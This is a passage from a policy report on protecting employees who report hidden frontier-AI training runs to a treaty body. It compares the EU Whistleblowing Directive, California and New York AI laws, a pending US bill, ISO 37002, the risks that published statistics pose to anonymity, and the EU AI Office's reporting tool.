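| The employer must then show | Duly justified grounds | By clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons |
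| Nobody has evidence of the motive | She wins | She loses |
| The lab shows a 60% chance that it would have dismissed her anyway | Depends on the national court | She wins, if her report contributed |

The last row is uncertain for the directive because Article 21(5) sets no standard of proof. A court applying a "more likely than not" standard might accept 60%. Recital 93 is stricter, since under it the employer should have to show that its action had no link to the report, but a recital only guides the reading of an article. A treaty would do best to combine the directive's first step with California's second.

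The presumption has two weaknesses in the test case. To use it, the engineer has to tell a court in State A that she made the report, which is what the treaty body has worked to hide. And if the lab wrongly suspects the training engineer and dismisses him, he can't use the presumption, because he never reported anything.

A different trigger would solve both problems. The treaty could presume retaliation whenever a lab, within a year of an inspection, harms someone who worked on the inspected project or knew about it. Nobody would have to reveal who had reported. Ganz and Koch recommend a related rule from another California law, SB 497, which presumes retaliation for 90 days after the protected activity. In the test case, 90 days from the report would end on 30 May, so a lab could avoid the presumption by waiting until June. Counting from the inspection is safer because that is when the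 lab has reason to look for a source. An honest lab would find it somewhat harder to dismiss a poor performer during that year, but it could still do so with proper records.

The speed of relief also matters. For an engineer whose visa depends on her job, a quick temporary order may be more useful than a final judgment two years later. Article 21(6) of the Directive calls for interim relief while a case continues but leaves the details to national law. SB 53 is much more precise. A court must grant temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and must consider the chilling effect on other employees. An appeal doesn't suspend the order.

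### Compensation, penalties and contracts

Article 21(8) requires full compensation "in accordance with national law", and much of an AI lab employee's pay may be equity (shares or rights tied to the company's value). Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. The federal bill they analyze would award double back pay. If half of an engineer's $557,000 is equity and a court excludes it, double back pay for one year comes to $557,000. She would have earned that anyway, so the doubling would add no penalty, and she might still lose unvested equity from earlier years. Gitau and colleagues describe American case law on such equity as thin and contested, so a treaty should name equity explicitly.

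Article 23(1) requires "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties for hindering or trying to hinder a report, for retaliation, and for vexatious lawsuits against people who report. It sets no amounts. Gitau and colleagues suggest up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation, which would be up to $50 million for a lab with revenue of $5 billion. By comparison, 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost $33.6 million for the ten-week run. Gitau and colleagues also propose prison terms for individuals who retaliate deliberately, since a manager may fear prison more than a fine on the company.

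Article 24 prevents any contract or workplace policy, including an agreement to take disputes to private arbitration, from waiving or limiting the directive's rights. In the best-known AI case, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI gave way after press coverage, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. Under Article 24, such a promise could not have blocked a report that the directive protects. But the directive does not give people a general right to criticize a former employer, and the dangers that worried Kokotajlo and others who signed an open letter that year were not necessarily illegal.

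An agreement that restricts reporting can deter an employee even when a court might refuse to enforce it, as the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out. SB 53 therefore forbids developers to make such agreements. The directive's penalty for hindering reports might have the same effect, depending on how each member state wrote it into law.

### Why the protections need State A

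If State A has no such law, almost all of this disappears. Each protection works only if somebody in State A acts:

| Protection | Who has to act | Result if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on retaliation | A court or labor authority | The dismissal stands |
| Immunity | Prosecutors and judges | State A can charge her, and the lab can sue her |
| Presumption | The court that hears her claim | She has to prove the lab's motive, if she can sue at all |
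| Penalties | Prosecutors or a regulator | The lab risks nothing |
| No waiver by contract | The court asked to enforce the contract | Her confidentiality agreement may bind her |
| Support | Any organization with money and lawyers | Someone outside State A can step in |

The treaty body has no courts or prosecutors, and it doesn't employ the engineer. A treaty could oblige State A to pass laws protecting the engineer, but if the government is behind the run, the engineer would need protection from the same state that enforces those laws.

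Some of the duties could instead fall on other member states. If she moves to State B and the lab sues her there for breaking her confidentiality agreement, the court can apply the treaty's immunity and dismiss the case. Other members could also agree not to enforce a State A court's judgment against her. These rules would not protect her while she lived in State A, but they would stop the lab from pursuing her abroad.

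ISO 37002 covers more kinds of harm than the directive. Its term "detrimental conduct" includes personal as well as work-related harm, so it extends to prosecution and physical harm. This definition would suit an employee who has more to fear from the police than from her manager. But the standard is meant for an organization that can order its own managers to stop, move a hostile supervisor or reinstate someone. A treaty body could apply it to its own staff, for instance by disciplining an inspector who carelessly mentioned a source, but it has no such power over the lab's managers or State A's police. The treaty should therefore use ISO's wide definition to describe the harm that states must prevent.

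### Recipients that American law protects

Whistleblower laws usually list the people and offices that may receive reports. An employee who reports to anyone else may have no protection, even if her information is accurate. This matters for a treaty body because many of the largest AI labs are in the United States, whose laws were written with American recipients in mind.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, no general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in the United States. Separate laws cover particular fields, such as railroads and food safety, and states add their own. California's SB 53 has been in force since the beginning of 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*). It protects disclosures to the state's Attorney General, "a federal authority", a person with authority over the employee, or another covered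 employee who can investigate or correct the problem, a list that does not include international bodies.

The employee in the test case might not meet SB 53's other conditions either. According to the National Law Review, the law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably excludes the finance director and may exclude the hardware engineer. The information also has to concern a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law's own rules for developers, and an undeclared run might involve neither.

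An older California statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, supports a better argument. It covers all employees, and the legislature's summary of SB 53, reproduced by Sidley Austin, describes it as protecting people who give information to, or testify before, "any public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry". A lawyer could argue that a treaty body carrying out an inspection is such a body. But the information must still disclose a violation of law, so the argument would work only if the treaty's duties had become part of American law, and an employee would be unwise to risk her career on it.

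New York's RAISE Act is even less help. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and made available in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The run in the test case, at 2.4 × 10^25 operations, is about a quarter of that threshold, and nobody has released the model. The act may not protect employees at all. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that an amendment removed the original bill's whistleblower provisions. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* lists whistleblower protections among the features of the act as amended in March 2026, but it gives them only a single line. MultiState describes the specific change, so it is safer to assume the act contains no such protections. WXXI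 News reported in October 2026 that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The proposed federal law, the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), comes closest to protecting reports to a treaty body. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025. It would protect reports made inside the company and reports to the Attorney General, the appropriate regulatory official, members and committees of Congress, and "a regulatory or law enforcement agency". The bill doesn't define "agency" or put the word "federal" before it, so one could argue that a treaty body qualifies. But Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, think it needs an amendment to cover even U.S. state regulators. If they are right, the current text is unlikely to cover an international organization. The bill also protects only a "lawful act", so it is unclear whether it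 would protect an employee when another law forbids sending the information abroad.

Its procedure would be slow for the employee in the test case. She would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to federal court only if 180 days passed without a final decision. Those 180 days are more than twice the length of the run.

The bill has not become law. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it in November 2026 as still pending, after Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current two-year term ends in early January 2027, and its supporters would then have to start again.

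Federal legislation could also affect the state laws. A congressional office quoted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) said that a package of AI bills would move the regulation of frontier safety from California, New York and Illinois to the federal government. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that by December 2026 one of the package's two authors was reworking its main safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, to override only weaker state laws. It is unclear how either version would affect SB 53's protection of employees.

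If the United States joined an AI treaty, Congress could close the gap in these laws by adding a few words that name the treaty body as a recipient of reports. An earlier American law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, shows how a small omission can leave employees unprotected. The act covers employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. According to Gitau and colleagues, two of the legislators who wrote it complained that officials had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary instead of the listed company itself. Congress later amended the act to include subsidiaries, but the change came too late for most of those employees.

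### Employees outside the United States

American protection also has a territorial limit. Liu Meng-Lin, a compliance officer for Siemens's healthcare business in China, told his superiors that he suspected corruption in sales of medical equipment to China and North Korea. He lost his job and sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 American financial law. In *Liu v. Siemens* (2014), a federal appeals court in New York ruled against him because the act's ban on retaliation doesn't apply abroad. Siemens securities were traded in New York, but that was not enough to bring the case under the act when the employee, the employer and the events were all elsewhere.

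The Supreme Court later narrowed the same provision in another way, holding in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. It doesn't protect someone who tells only her employer, and by the same logic it wouldn't protect someone who tells only an international body.

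The AI Whistleblower Protection Act contains no statement that it applies outside the United States, so a court that followed *Liu* would probably apply it only there. If State A is the United States, the employee's problem is the list of recipients. If State A is another country, she can't rely on American law merely because the lab has American investors.

### Article 6(4) as a model clause

The EU directive would not protect a report to a treaty body either, because a confidential message to an international organization is not an internal report, a report to a national authority or a public disclosure. An engineer in Lyon who believed that her government was colluding with a lab might therefore be protected if she told a newspaper but not if she confidentially told the treaty body. The breach she reported would also have to fall within the directive's scope, which has included the EU's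 AI Act since August 2026 but does not include a future AI treaty.

Inside the EU, Article 6(4) already solves a similar problem by protecting people who report to EU bodies "under the same conditions as persons who report externally". The protections that national law already had to provide also cover reports to those bodies, so the EU didn't have to write a second set.

A treaty could use the same method:

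1. Anyone who reports a breach of the treaty to the treaty body has at least the protection that the state concerned gives to people who report to its own authorities.
2. Whatever its other laws provide, each state gives such people immunity for necessary disclosures, a presumption that harm was retaliation, quick interim relief and full compensation.

The first sentence is attractive to governments because it only requires them to treat two kinds of recipient equally. That would be enough in a country that already has a good law, but the second sentence is necessary because equal treatment is worthless in a state that protects nobody. Article 6(4) of the EU directive does not need a similar sentence because the rest of the directive sets the minimum protection.

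A state should not be able to make protection conditional on reporting to its own authority first, because in the test case that would require the employee to warn the suspect. States may object that equal treatment lets employees bypass national authorities, but the directive already lets people bypass their employers for much the same reason. A state that wants to hear reports first could make its own authority more trustworthy.

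### A duty to report

The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention would go further than Article 6(4) by requiring individuals to report violations, as well as giving them a right to protection if they did. Lawyers, scientists and disarmament experts drafted it in 1997 as an example of a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons, and revised it in 2007.

The main advantage of the duty to report is that an engineer who reports a hidden run can tell a court that the law required her to. This is a stronger defense against a claim that she broke her confidentiality agreement than saying the law allowed it. The duty might also make reporting feel less like disloyalty to her colleagues.

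For an AI treaty, the drawbacks of a duty to report seem greater. If only one of the six employees reports the run, the other five have broken the law, even those who kept silent out of fear, and the threat of punishment would give them a new reason to help the lab hide the run. The duty would also discourage late reports. Many whistleblowers first raise a problem several times inside the organization, so an employee might not contact the treaty body until six weeks after learning of the run. Her report would then be an admission that she should have reported sooner. A treaty should protect people who report without punishing those who don't. It could still let the engineer plead that she acted in the interest of the treaty, which would give her much of the defense that a duty would.

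### Help that needs no permission from State A

Support is the only one of the directive's protections that a treaty body could largely provide by itself. Private groups already provide some of it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit, connects AI employees with lawyers who often work for free and offers grants for legal defense. Through its Third Opinion service, employees can ask independent experts about a concern anonymously and without revealing confidential information.

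A treaty body could pay for similar advice but should not provide it directly. The reports office wants the employee's information, so it has a conflict of interest in advising her whether reporting is too dangerous. An independent lawyer who knows State A's law could advise her instead. The lawyer should be outside State A, and the employee should be able to reach them without a payment or appointment that State A could trace.

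A legal and hardship fund would be more expensive. If half of an engineer's $557,000 annual pay is cash, replacing that half for two years would cost $557,000. Doing this for five engineers would cost about $2.8 million, more than the $2 million annual budget of the reports office in the earlier example. The fund should therefore cover only lawyers and a modest living allowance. The engineer would have to seek the rest as compensation from the lab, and she might not get it.

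Paying an employee who reports can also harm her. If she is one of six suspects, a transfer from an international organization would identify her, and State A could present it as payment for spying. The fund should pay only for losses that have already happened, publish its rules to make clear that the payments are not rewards, and pay her lawyer directly where possible. In some cases it should wait until she has left the country.

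The treaty body could also issue certificates, as Article 20(1)(b) envisages for national authorities, confirming that a person made a report on a certain date, that the report concerned a breach of the treaty, and that her belief was reasonable. A court in State A could ignore the certificate, but an asylum officer in State B would probably take it seriously, since it explains why her government might want to punish her. The treaty body should keep the certificate until she asks for it, then send it directly to the officer so that she never has to carry it across a border.

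### What relocation would require of states

Some employees will be safe only abroad, but a treaty body can't admit anyone to a country. Governments would have to make several decisions to provide the asylum and safe travel promised in Article X of the draft treaty.

The first protection is permission to enter another member state. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee must already be outside her own country, so an engineer still at home in State A can't obtain that status. Another member state would have to give her a visa before she left. It should be an ordinary visitor's or worker's visa, because one marked as humanitarian would alert the border police. A few officials would also have to make the decision quickly and on their own, since many people handle a normal application.

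She then needs permission to stay and work, and her family needs to be allowed to stay with her, because relatives who remain behind can become hostages. The host state would have to promise not to extradite her for the disclosure or for the acts that the treaty's immunity covers. It would also want to check her story, because State A could use the program to place an agent at a foreign lab.

Leaving the country is the hardest part, because State A controls whether the engineer can go. A treaty can forbid exit bans and passport confiscation, but a government that is hiding a training run may use them anyway. If she leaves before the inspection, she will be the only one of the six missing, but if she waits, the lab may be close to identifying her by the time the inspectors arrive.

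Inspectors could make departure less revealing by interviewing all six employees and offering each the choice to continue the interview abroad, with close family. UN Security Council Resolution 1441 (2002) similarly allowed weapons inspectors in Iraq to interview people outside the country and to help them and their families leave. Anyone who accepted would still attract suspicion, and State A could pressure all six to refuse. But the offer would not identify anyone, and State A would have to break the treaty openly to stop an employee at the airport.

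## Publication, review and the record of national authorities

Nearly everything the reports office does has to stay secret, so neither an employee deciding whether to report nor the governments that pay for the office can watch it work. From outside, an office that acknowledged reports but never checked them would look much like a good one. To address this, the EU directive requires authorities to publish their procedures and review them regularly, and requires states to send the European Commission yearly figures on reports.

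### What an authority has to publish

Article 13 of the EU Whistleblowing Directive requires each authority to publish eight items in a separate, easily found section of its website. Some explain how the authority works, including how to contact it, whether it records phone calls, how it may ask for more information, and how it follows up on reports. Others explain the law, including the conditions for protection, the remedies against retaliation, and when a person is not liable for breaching confidentiality.

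A treaty body could publish the first kind of information as soon as it had written its rules. The second kind is harder because it depends on the law of each member state. A general promise of "protection under the treaty" would mislead an engineer whose country had never passed the necessary law. The body should therefore publish a page for each country, written by lawyers who don't work for the reports office. On State A's page, they might have to warn that a report could lead to prosecution and that the state's courts don't yet recognize the treaty's immunity. State A would resent the warning, which would also put some people off reporting. But without it, those people would be taking a risk that the office knew about but hadn't disclosed.

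This section, like the inbox, should be on the body's main website, because a network operator can normally see which site a person visits over an encrypted connection but not which page.

### Reviews and annual figures

Under Article 14, authorities must review their procedures at least once every three years and adapt them, taking account of their own experience and that of other authorities. They can do the review themselves, and they don't have to publish the result.

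EU authorities can at least learn from one another. *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev*, published by Slovenia's anti-corruption commission (Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije), reports that experts from all 27 member states compared their experience at the eleventh meeting of an expert group in Brussels. A treaty body would have to learn from nuclear and chemical inspectorates, and from national authorities whose sources face smaller risks.

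Three years is also a long time in this field, enough for fifteen consecutive ten-week training runs. A treaty body should hold an extra review whenever a violation comes to light by other means, such as satellite images. The reviewers would search the office's files for a report about the violation, and could then examine why the office had mistakenly rejected it or why nobody had made one.

Article 27(2) requires states to send the Commission annual figures on the reports their authorities received, the resulting investigations and proceedings, and their outcomes. The figures must also include the estimated financial damage and the sums recovered, if established. But the duty applies only to figures "available at a central level", so a state that doesn't collect them centrally doesn't have to report them. Slovenia has closed this gap by having its authorities and the organizations that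 must have internal channels send the anti-corruption commission data by 1 March each year on all the reports they received the year before.

The Directive's list of annual state statistics leaves out the time authorities take to give feedback, the share of anonymous reports, and how many people suffered retaliation. An authority could miss every deadline without the figures showing it. The public may not see the figures, because Article 27(4) requires the Commission to publish its own reports but not the states' annual statistics.

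### Indicators and audits in ISO 37002

ISO 37002 includes evaluation in the running of a whistleblowing system, in a cycle that a treaty body could follow without anyone's permission. Clause 9 covers monitoring, with a subclause on indicators, as well as internal audit and management review. Clause 10 covers continual improvement and corrective action.

Passing an audit would prove less than it seems to, however. ISO defines an audit as a process for determining "the extent to which the audit criteria are fulfilled". If the criteria concern training, records and punctual messages, an audit can establish that the office has all of these, but not that it finds hidden training runs. Compare two invented offices:

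| | Office 1 | Office 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports read within a day | 100% | 85% |
| Staff with current training | 100% | 70% |
| Messages to sources sent on time | 100% | 80% |
| Hidden runs that employees reported | 5 | 5 |
| Hidden runs that inspectors found | 0 | 4 |

Office 1 would get the better audit even though Office 2 does the better work. In practice, nobody would know how many of the reported runs were real, so the quality of the two offices' work could not be compared.

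Some indicators can also improve while the work gets worse. In the earlier example of 1,000 anonymous reports, requiring a second verified detail raised the share of inspections that found a run, but the office missed seven more runs. A director judged on that share would be tempted to inspect only the cases most likely to reveal a run. The number of reports is also a poor target, because it may fall when labs obey the treaty or when their employees are afraid to report.

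An auditor could measure the office's performance more directly by sending in test reports with known answers. The auditor might invent 20 reports a year and check whether staff read them in time, asked sensible questions and protected the supposed source. The auditor would have to withdraw each report before it led to an inspection request. The tests would expose a careless office but might miss occasional lapses, since an office that handled all 20 correctly could plausibly still have a true failure rate as high as 14%.

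### How states enacted the directive

Most member states were late in putting the directive into national law, even though a strong court could enforce it. By the deadline of 17 December 2021, only Malta, Portugal and Sweden had notified complete laws, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)269* (2024), its report on the national laws. Eight more states followed in 2022 and thirteen in 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against all 24 late states in January 2022 and took six of them to court in March 2023.

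The Court of Justice ruled against Poland in April 2024 and against the other five on 6 March 2025. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Failure to fulfil obligations* (2025), a press release, gives the sums for those five:

| State | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Germany | €34,000,000 |
| Czech Republic | €2,300,000 |
| Hungary | €1,750,000 |
| Estonia | €500,000, plus €1,500 a day if it still had no complete law |
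| Luxembourg | €375,000 |

Germany had argued that it wanted to protect whistleblowers more widely than the directive required, and that the 2021 elections and a dispute between its legislative chambers had delayed the law. The Court answered that a state can't use its domestic circumstances to excuse a breach of EU law, according to eucrim's *ECJ Ordered Several Member States to Financial Penalties*.

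These judgments came more than three years after the deadline, even though they followed the faster of the two procedures. If a state has notified no law, the Court can fine it in the first judgment. If a state has passed a defective law, the Commission normally has to win one case, wait to see whether the state complies, and then bring another before the Court can impose a fine. Passing a good law late therefore carries a greater risk of fines than passing a poor one on time.

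National laws often implement the Directive poorly. The European Commission found that about half of the states it assessed had incorrectly enacted the duty to pass reports on to the right authority, and most had narrowed whistleblowers' immunity from lawsuits. Several required people to report internally first, and several put too much of the burden of proof on the employee. Some did not explicitly protect people who report to EU institutions, which is the protection a treaty body would most want to copy.

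About half of the states had also mishandled the rule on how a person obtained the information, mostly by leaving out the word "self-standing". The European Commission reads a self-standing offense as one that is unrelated to the report or unnecessary for revealing the breach. On that reading, State A couldn't prosecute the engineer for opening a log if she needed it to reveal the run. A treaty should include this definition, because a state that drops the word can remove the immunity while appearing to enact it.

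According to the Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026), all 27 member states had whistleblowing laws by April 2026, but none fully complied with the Directive, and the Commission had brought no enforcement action over the laws' content. The Monitor is a campaigning project, so it has reason to judge strictly, but the Commission has also found problems with compliance.

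Most of these failures concern provisions that depend on a duty placed on states, and a treaty body should expect states to comply less if no court can fine them. Even fines might not be enough. Germany's fine was about equal to the $33.6 million it would cost to rent chips for the ten-week run in the test case, and a government that badly wanted the model might pay it.

The treaty could give the exact wording of the immunity and the presumption of retaliation for states to enact, since many of the EU's problems came from phrases missing from national laws. It could also treat a state's duty to legislate as unmet until independent lawyers had checked the national law, so that passing a defective law would not satisfy the duty.

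Withholding benefits from states may work better than fining them. *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* (Nowers and Terracol, 2026) reports that the Commission has also obtained changes by giving informal feedback and withholding funds, reportedly in Slovakia and Romania. According to the Whistleblowing Monitor, Slovakia's government dropped its plan to abolish the national whistleblowing authority after EU enforcement and a court suspension. An AI treaty might similarly make access to advanced chips depend on a working whistleblower law, if the states that control the chips agreed.

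### The overdue evaluation

Article 27(3) required the Commission to report by 17 December 2025 on how the directive has worked. The Commission's earlier report, due in December 2023, appeared in July 2024. It assessed only the national laws, partly because there was too little meaningful information about how states were applying them. The Commission then promised its evaluation of the directive by the end of 2026.

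The European Commission began its evaluation of the directive in August 2025 and ran a public questionnaire from 28 January to 22 April 2026. In June, the EESC (2026) described the evaluation as still in progress. In late August, more than eight months after the legal deadline, the Commission's web page *Protection for whistleblowers* still listed only the 2024 report, and there was no official conclusion on whether the directive works.

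According to the Whistleblowing Monitor's *EU Evaluation of Whistleblowing Directive Now Underway*, the evaluation will cover whether the directive has encouraged reporting and strengthened protection, whether its benefits justify its costs, and whether it still meets current needs. Incomplete annual figures will make the first two questions hard to answer.

Other evidence is mixed. The EESC, an EU advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups, visited five countries for its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*, which credits the national laws with clearer rules and stronger reporting channels but finds major gaps in practice. Nowers and Terracol see wider use of internal channels, rising numbers of reports in some countries, and a handful of significant penalties for retaliation.

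More than half of the 74 responses to the Commission's call for evidence came from individual whistleblowers, most of them from Ireland, and many described bad experiences. This doesn't show that Ireland treats whistleblowers worse than other countries do. People who had a good experience have less reason to write to the Commission, and the call may have had more publicity in Ireland.

NEIWA, the network of national authorities, wants the directive amended, partly to make every external channel collect and publish standardized data. Nowers and Terracol think the main problem is poor application rather than the text. They fear that reopening the text would let business groups get the threshold for internal channels raised from 50 workers to 250. They would rather have the Commission publish the annual data it already receives. A treaty is usually harder to amend than a directive, so its drafters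 should settle the data rules at the start and put them in an annex that members can update easily.

### Why national counts can't be compared

NEIWA considers the figures that states send under Article 27 partial and often not comparable. Some authorities don't have even basic numbers, such as how often anonymous reports lead to investigations. A few countries publish detailed yearly data, but a ranking based on them would mostly reflect differences in law:

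| National rule | Effect on the count |
|---|---|
| The law covers serious breaches of national law as well as EU law | Higher |
| Employees must report internally first | Lower |
| Authorities may not accept anonymous reports | Lower |
| A person who goes straight to the police doesn't count as a whistleblower | Lower, especially for crimes |
| The law excludes military or intelligence staff | Lower |

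Suppose 1,000 people contact the authorities in each of two countries with the same mix of complaints, and each country investigates the same 90 cases. The first country counts all 1,000 contacts as reports, so it appears to investigate 9% of them. The second counts only the 360 signed reports within the scope of the directive, so it appears to investigate 25%, although both countries have done the same work.

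Speed is also hard to compare, because authorities may start the feedback period on different dates. A high or low count can have good or bad causes.

A treaty body would avoid much of this, because one office would apply one definition to reports about every country. But publishing good figures for each country could expose the people who made the reports.

### One report from State A

Suppose the treaty body publishes an annual count of reports about each country. State A's count has always been zero, but in the year of the hidden run it is one.

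The body had attributed the inspection to power data, so the lab's managers think there is only a 30% chance that one of their people talked. If nobody reported the run, they think there was a 10% chance of a report about something else in State A that year. Once they see a report from State A in the table, the chance that one of their people talked rises to about 80%. The average chance for the six suspects rises from 5% to about 13%.

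More detail in the table makes the source easier to identify. If the table shows that the report came in at a meeting, and only two of the six traveled abroad that year, each of those two has about a 40% chance of being the source. The publication date also affects the source's protection. The inspectors left on 28 March. If the table came out the following April, the lab would learn of the report just after the proposed one-year presumption of retaliation had expired.

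If a treaty body copied Article 16(1)'s rule on information that could identify a source, it would have to apply the rule to statistics as well as files.

Replacing small numbers with "fewer than five" isn't enough to hide them. If the worldwide total is 23 and the table shows 14 for State B and 8 for State C, anyone can work out that State A had one. Publishing a zero is also dangerous, because a government hiding a run can learn from it that nobody has reported the run yet.

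### Delayed figures, pooled figures and outside audit

The treaty body could publish less, but each way of doing so hides something that outsiders have good reason to want:

| Method | What it hides | Remaining risk to the source |
|---|---|---|
| Figures for each country, five years late | Whether the office is working now | She may still live in State A |
| One worldwide figure each year | Whether anyone in State A uses the channel, and whether the office neglects reports about powerful members | Small if many countries contribute |
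| Outside audit, with only a general opinion published | The evidence behind the opinion | The auditor may leak what the files contain |

Delaying publication is the weakest protection. The engineer might still work at the lab after five years, and there might be no time limit on prosecuting someone for revealing state secrets. Delay would also hide a bad office's failures until its head had left.

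Pooling works better if enough reports come from enough places. If only two states had labs capable of very large runs, a worldwide figure would reveal nearly as much as separate ones. A government that had planted reports could also subtract them from the total. The body might publish a yearly total only when it covered at least 20 reports from five countries, and otherwise combine it with the next year's. It should never publish overlapping totals, since readers could subtract one from the other.

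Pooled figures, such as the share of reports that staff read within a day, can still show whether the office meets its deadlines, but not whether it is slower when the suspect is a major contributor to the budget. Only an auditor who sees the record for each country can check that. The auditor should answer the same questions every year, including whether the office applied the same rules to reports about every member. The auditor needs the dates and decisions in each case but not the names, and rarely the reports themselves.

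The body can safely publish the number of challenge inspections in each country, because the host government already knows about them. The figures must not show what prompted each inspection, or they would amount to a count of reports. The public could then see whether the body ever inspects powerful states and how often it finds something. An employee in State A would not learn from the figures whether anyone in her country had used the channel before her, or what had happened to them.

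## The EU AI Office's channel for reports about AI developers

The EU, a supranational organization, already takes reports about AI developers, many of them based outside its territory. Its AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The office opened the AI Act Whistleblower Tool in November 2025. *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), describes the tool as the first of its kind anywhere. AIWI, a nonprofit that connects AI employees with lawyers, gave some advice on the tool's policies, so it isn't a neutral judge of them.

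### How the tool works

According to the European Commission, the AI Office's whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models (large models that can do many different tasks) or of AI systems that the Office supervises. The Commission's FAQ on the tool, quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), lists current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and board members. Users can report anonymously, in any official EU language, and attach documents. They can also check progress and answer the Office's questions through a secure inbox without giving their names.

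A neighbor who photographed a lab's cooling equipment has no such connection, and the Office's other channels wouldn't help him. The European Commission's public complaints tool requires a name and contact details, and it excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of model providers. A third channel takes complaints about those duties, but only from companies that build products on someone else's model (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

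According to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Office confirms receipt within seven working days, decides within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. AIWI, which worked from the Commission's published documents, also reports seven days and three to six months, but only Pingen gives the fourteen-day limit. The Commission's main page on the tool mentions no time limits.

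Fourteen working days take 18 to 20 calendar days, even without a public holiday. In the test case, the employee might learn only on day 20 that she had written to the right office. Under the rule proposed earlier for urgent reports, a treaty body would have decided by day 17 whether to request an inspection.

The web address of the AI Office's reporting tool is a weakness. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the address on its page *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*. The address belongs to a separate reporting platform and contains the word "whistleblower", so a lab that logs its network traffic could see that somebody had opened the tool.

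Accepting reports in all 24 official EU languages can also weaken confidentiality. AIWI reports that three designated staff members receive all reports. They are unlikely to read every language between them, so some reports will need a translator, which gives one more person access. An unusual language can also identify the source, for example if only one of six suspects speaks Estonian. A treaty body would need to accept more languages, starting with Chinese, and should advise people to write in the language most of their colleagues use.

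### What binds the Commission

The AI Office is not a national authority, so the Whistleblowing Directive's rules on handling reports don't bind it, and most of its commitments are not legally binding. According to AIWI, the Office voluntarily adopted the directive's confidentiality standards, and no other EU-level body had done so.

| | National authority | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming receipt | Seven days, by law | Seven working days, by promise |
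| Feedback | Three or six months, by law | Three or six months, by promise |
| Consent before revealing a source to outsiders | Required by law, with exceptions | Required by promise |
| Protection of personal data | Required by law | Required by law |

The data protection law in the last row is Regulation 2018/1725, which covers the EU's own institutions. The European Central Bank cites it in the privacy statement for its whistleblowing platform. EU officials also have a treaty duty of professional secrecy, which continues after they leave their posts. Neither the regulation nor the treaty duty includes a consent rule like the one in Article 16(1) of the directive.

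The Commission could change its policy after a report arrives. EU courts sometimes hold an institution to precise assurances it has given, so the policy's promises may have some legal force. But a source could rely on them only by suing after the harm had occurred, which would mean giving up her anonymity. A treaty body should handle each report under the rules in force on the day it arrived, so that later changes cannot weaken the terms on which the source decided to report.

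The directive binds the EU member states where a source may work. Under Article 6(4), those states must also protect people who report to the AI Office, provided the directive covers the kind of breach they report.

### Article 87 and the late start of protection

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to the reporting of infringements of the act and to the protection of people who report them. Without Article 87, an employee would have to show that her report also concerned a field already on the directive's list, such as product safety or data protection.

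The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but it applies in stages. According to the European Commission's general FAQ on the act, the duties of model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025. Article 87 belongs to the chapter on monitoring and enforcement, most of which did not apply until the act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. For a year, therefore, employees who reported a breach of those duties could not be certain of protection.

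The tool opened in the middle of that year. The Commission told users that they had no legal protection if an employer retaliated against them for breaking a non-disclosure agreement. AIWI argued that the directive already covered the AI Act because the Act is a product safety law. A court might have agreed, but the directive ties its protection to the laws it lists and is five years older than the AI Act, so an employee who relied on this argument would have risked her job.

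The gap may still hurt people who reported early. Article 6(1) of the directive requires that a person had reasonable grounds to believe, at the time of reporting, that the information fell within its scope. An engineer who used the tool in March 2026 and loses her job in December may have reported too early to be protected. A treaty should protect people regardless of when they reported, or the treaty body should not open its channel until the protection begins.

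The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, a week before whistleblower protection was due to start. According to the National Law Review, the amendments postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. They probably didn't change Article 87, since the Commission's summary of its original proposal lists no change to whistleblowing, although the Parliament and the Council could have added one. But because of the postponement, an employee who reports their company for ignoring a high-risk duty in 2026 isn't reporting a breach.

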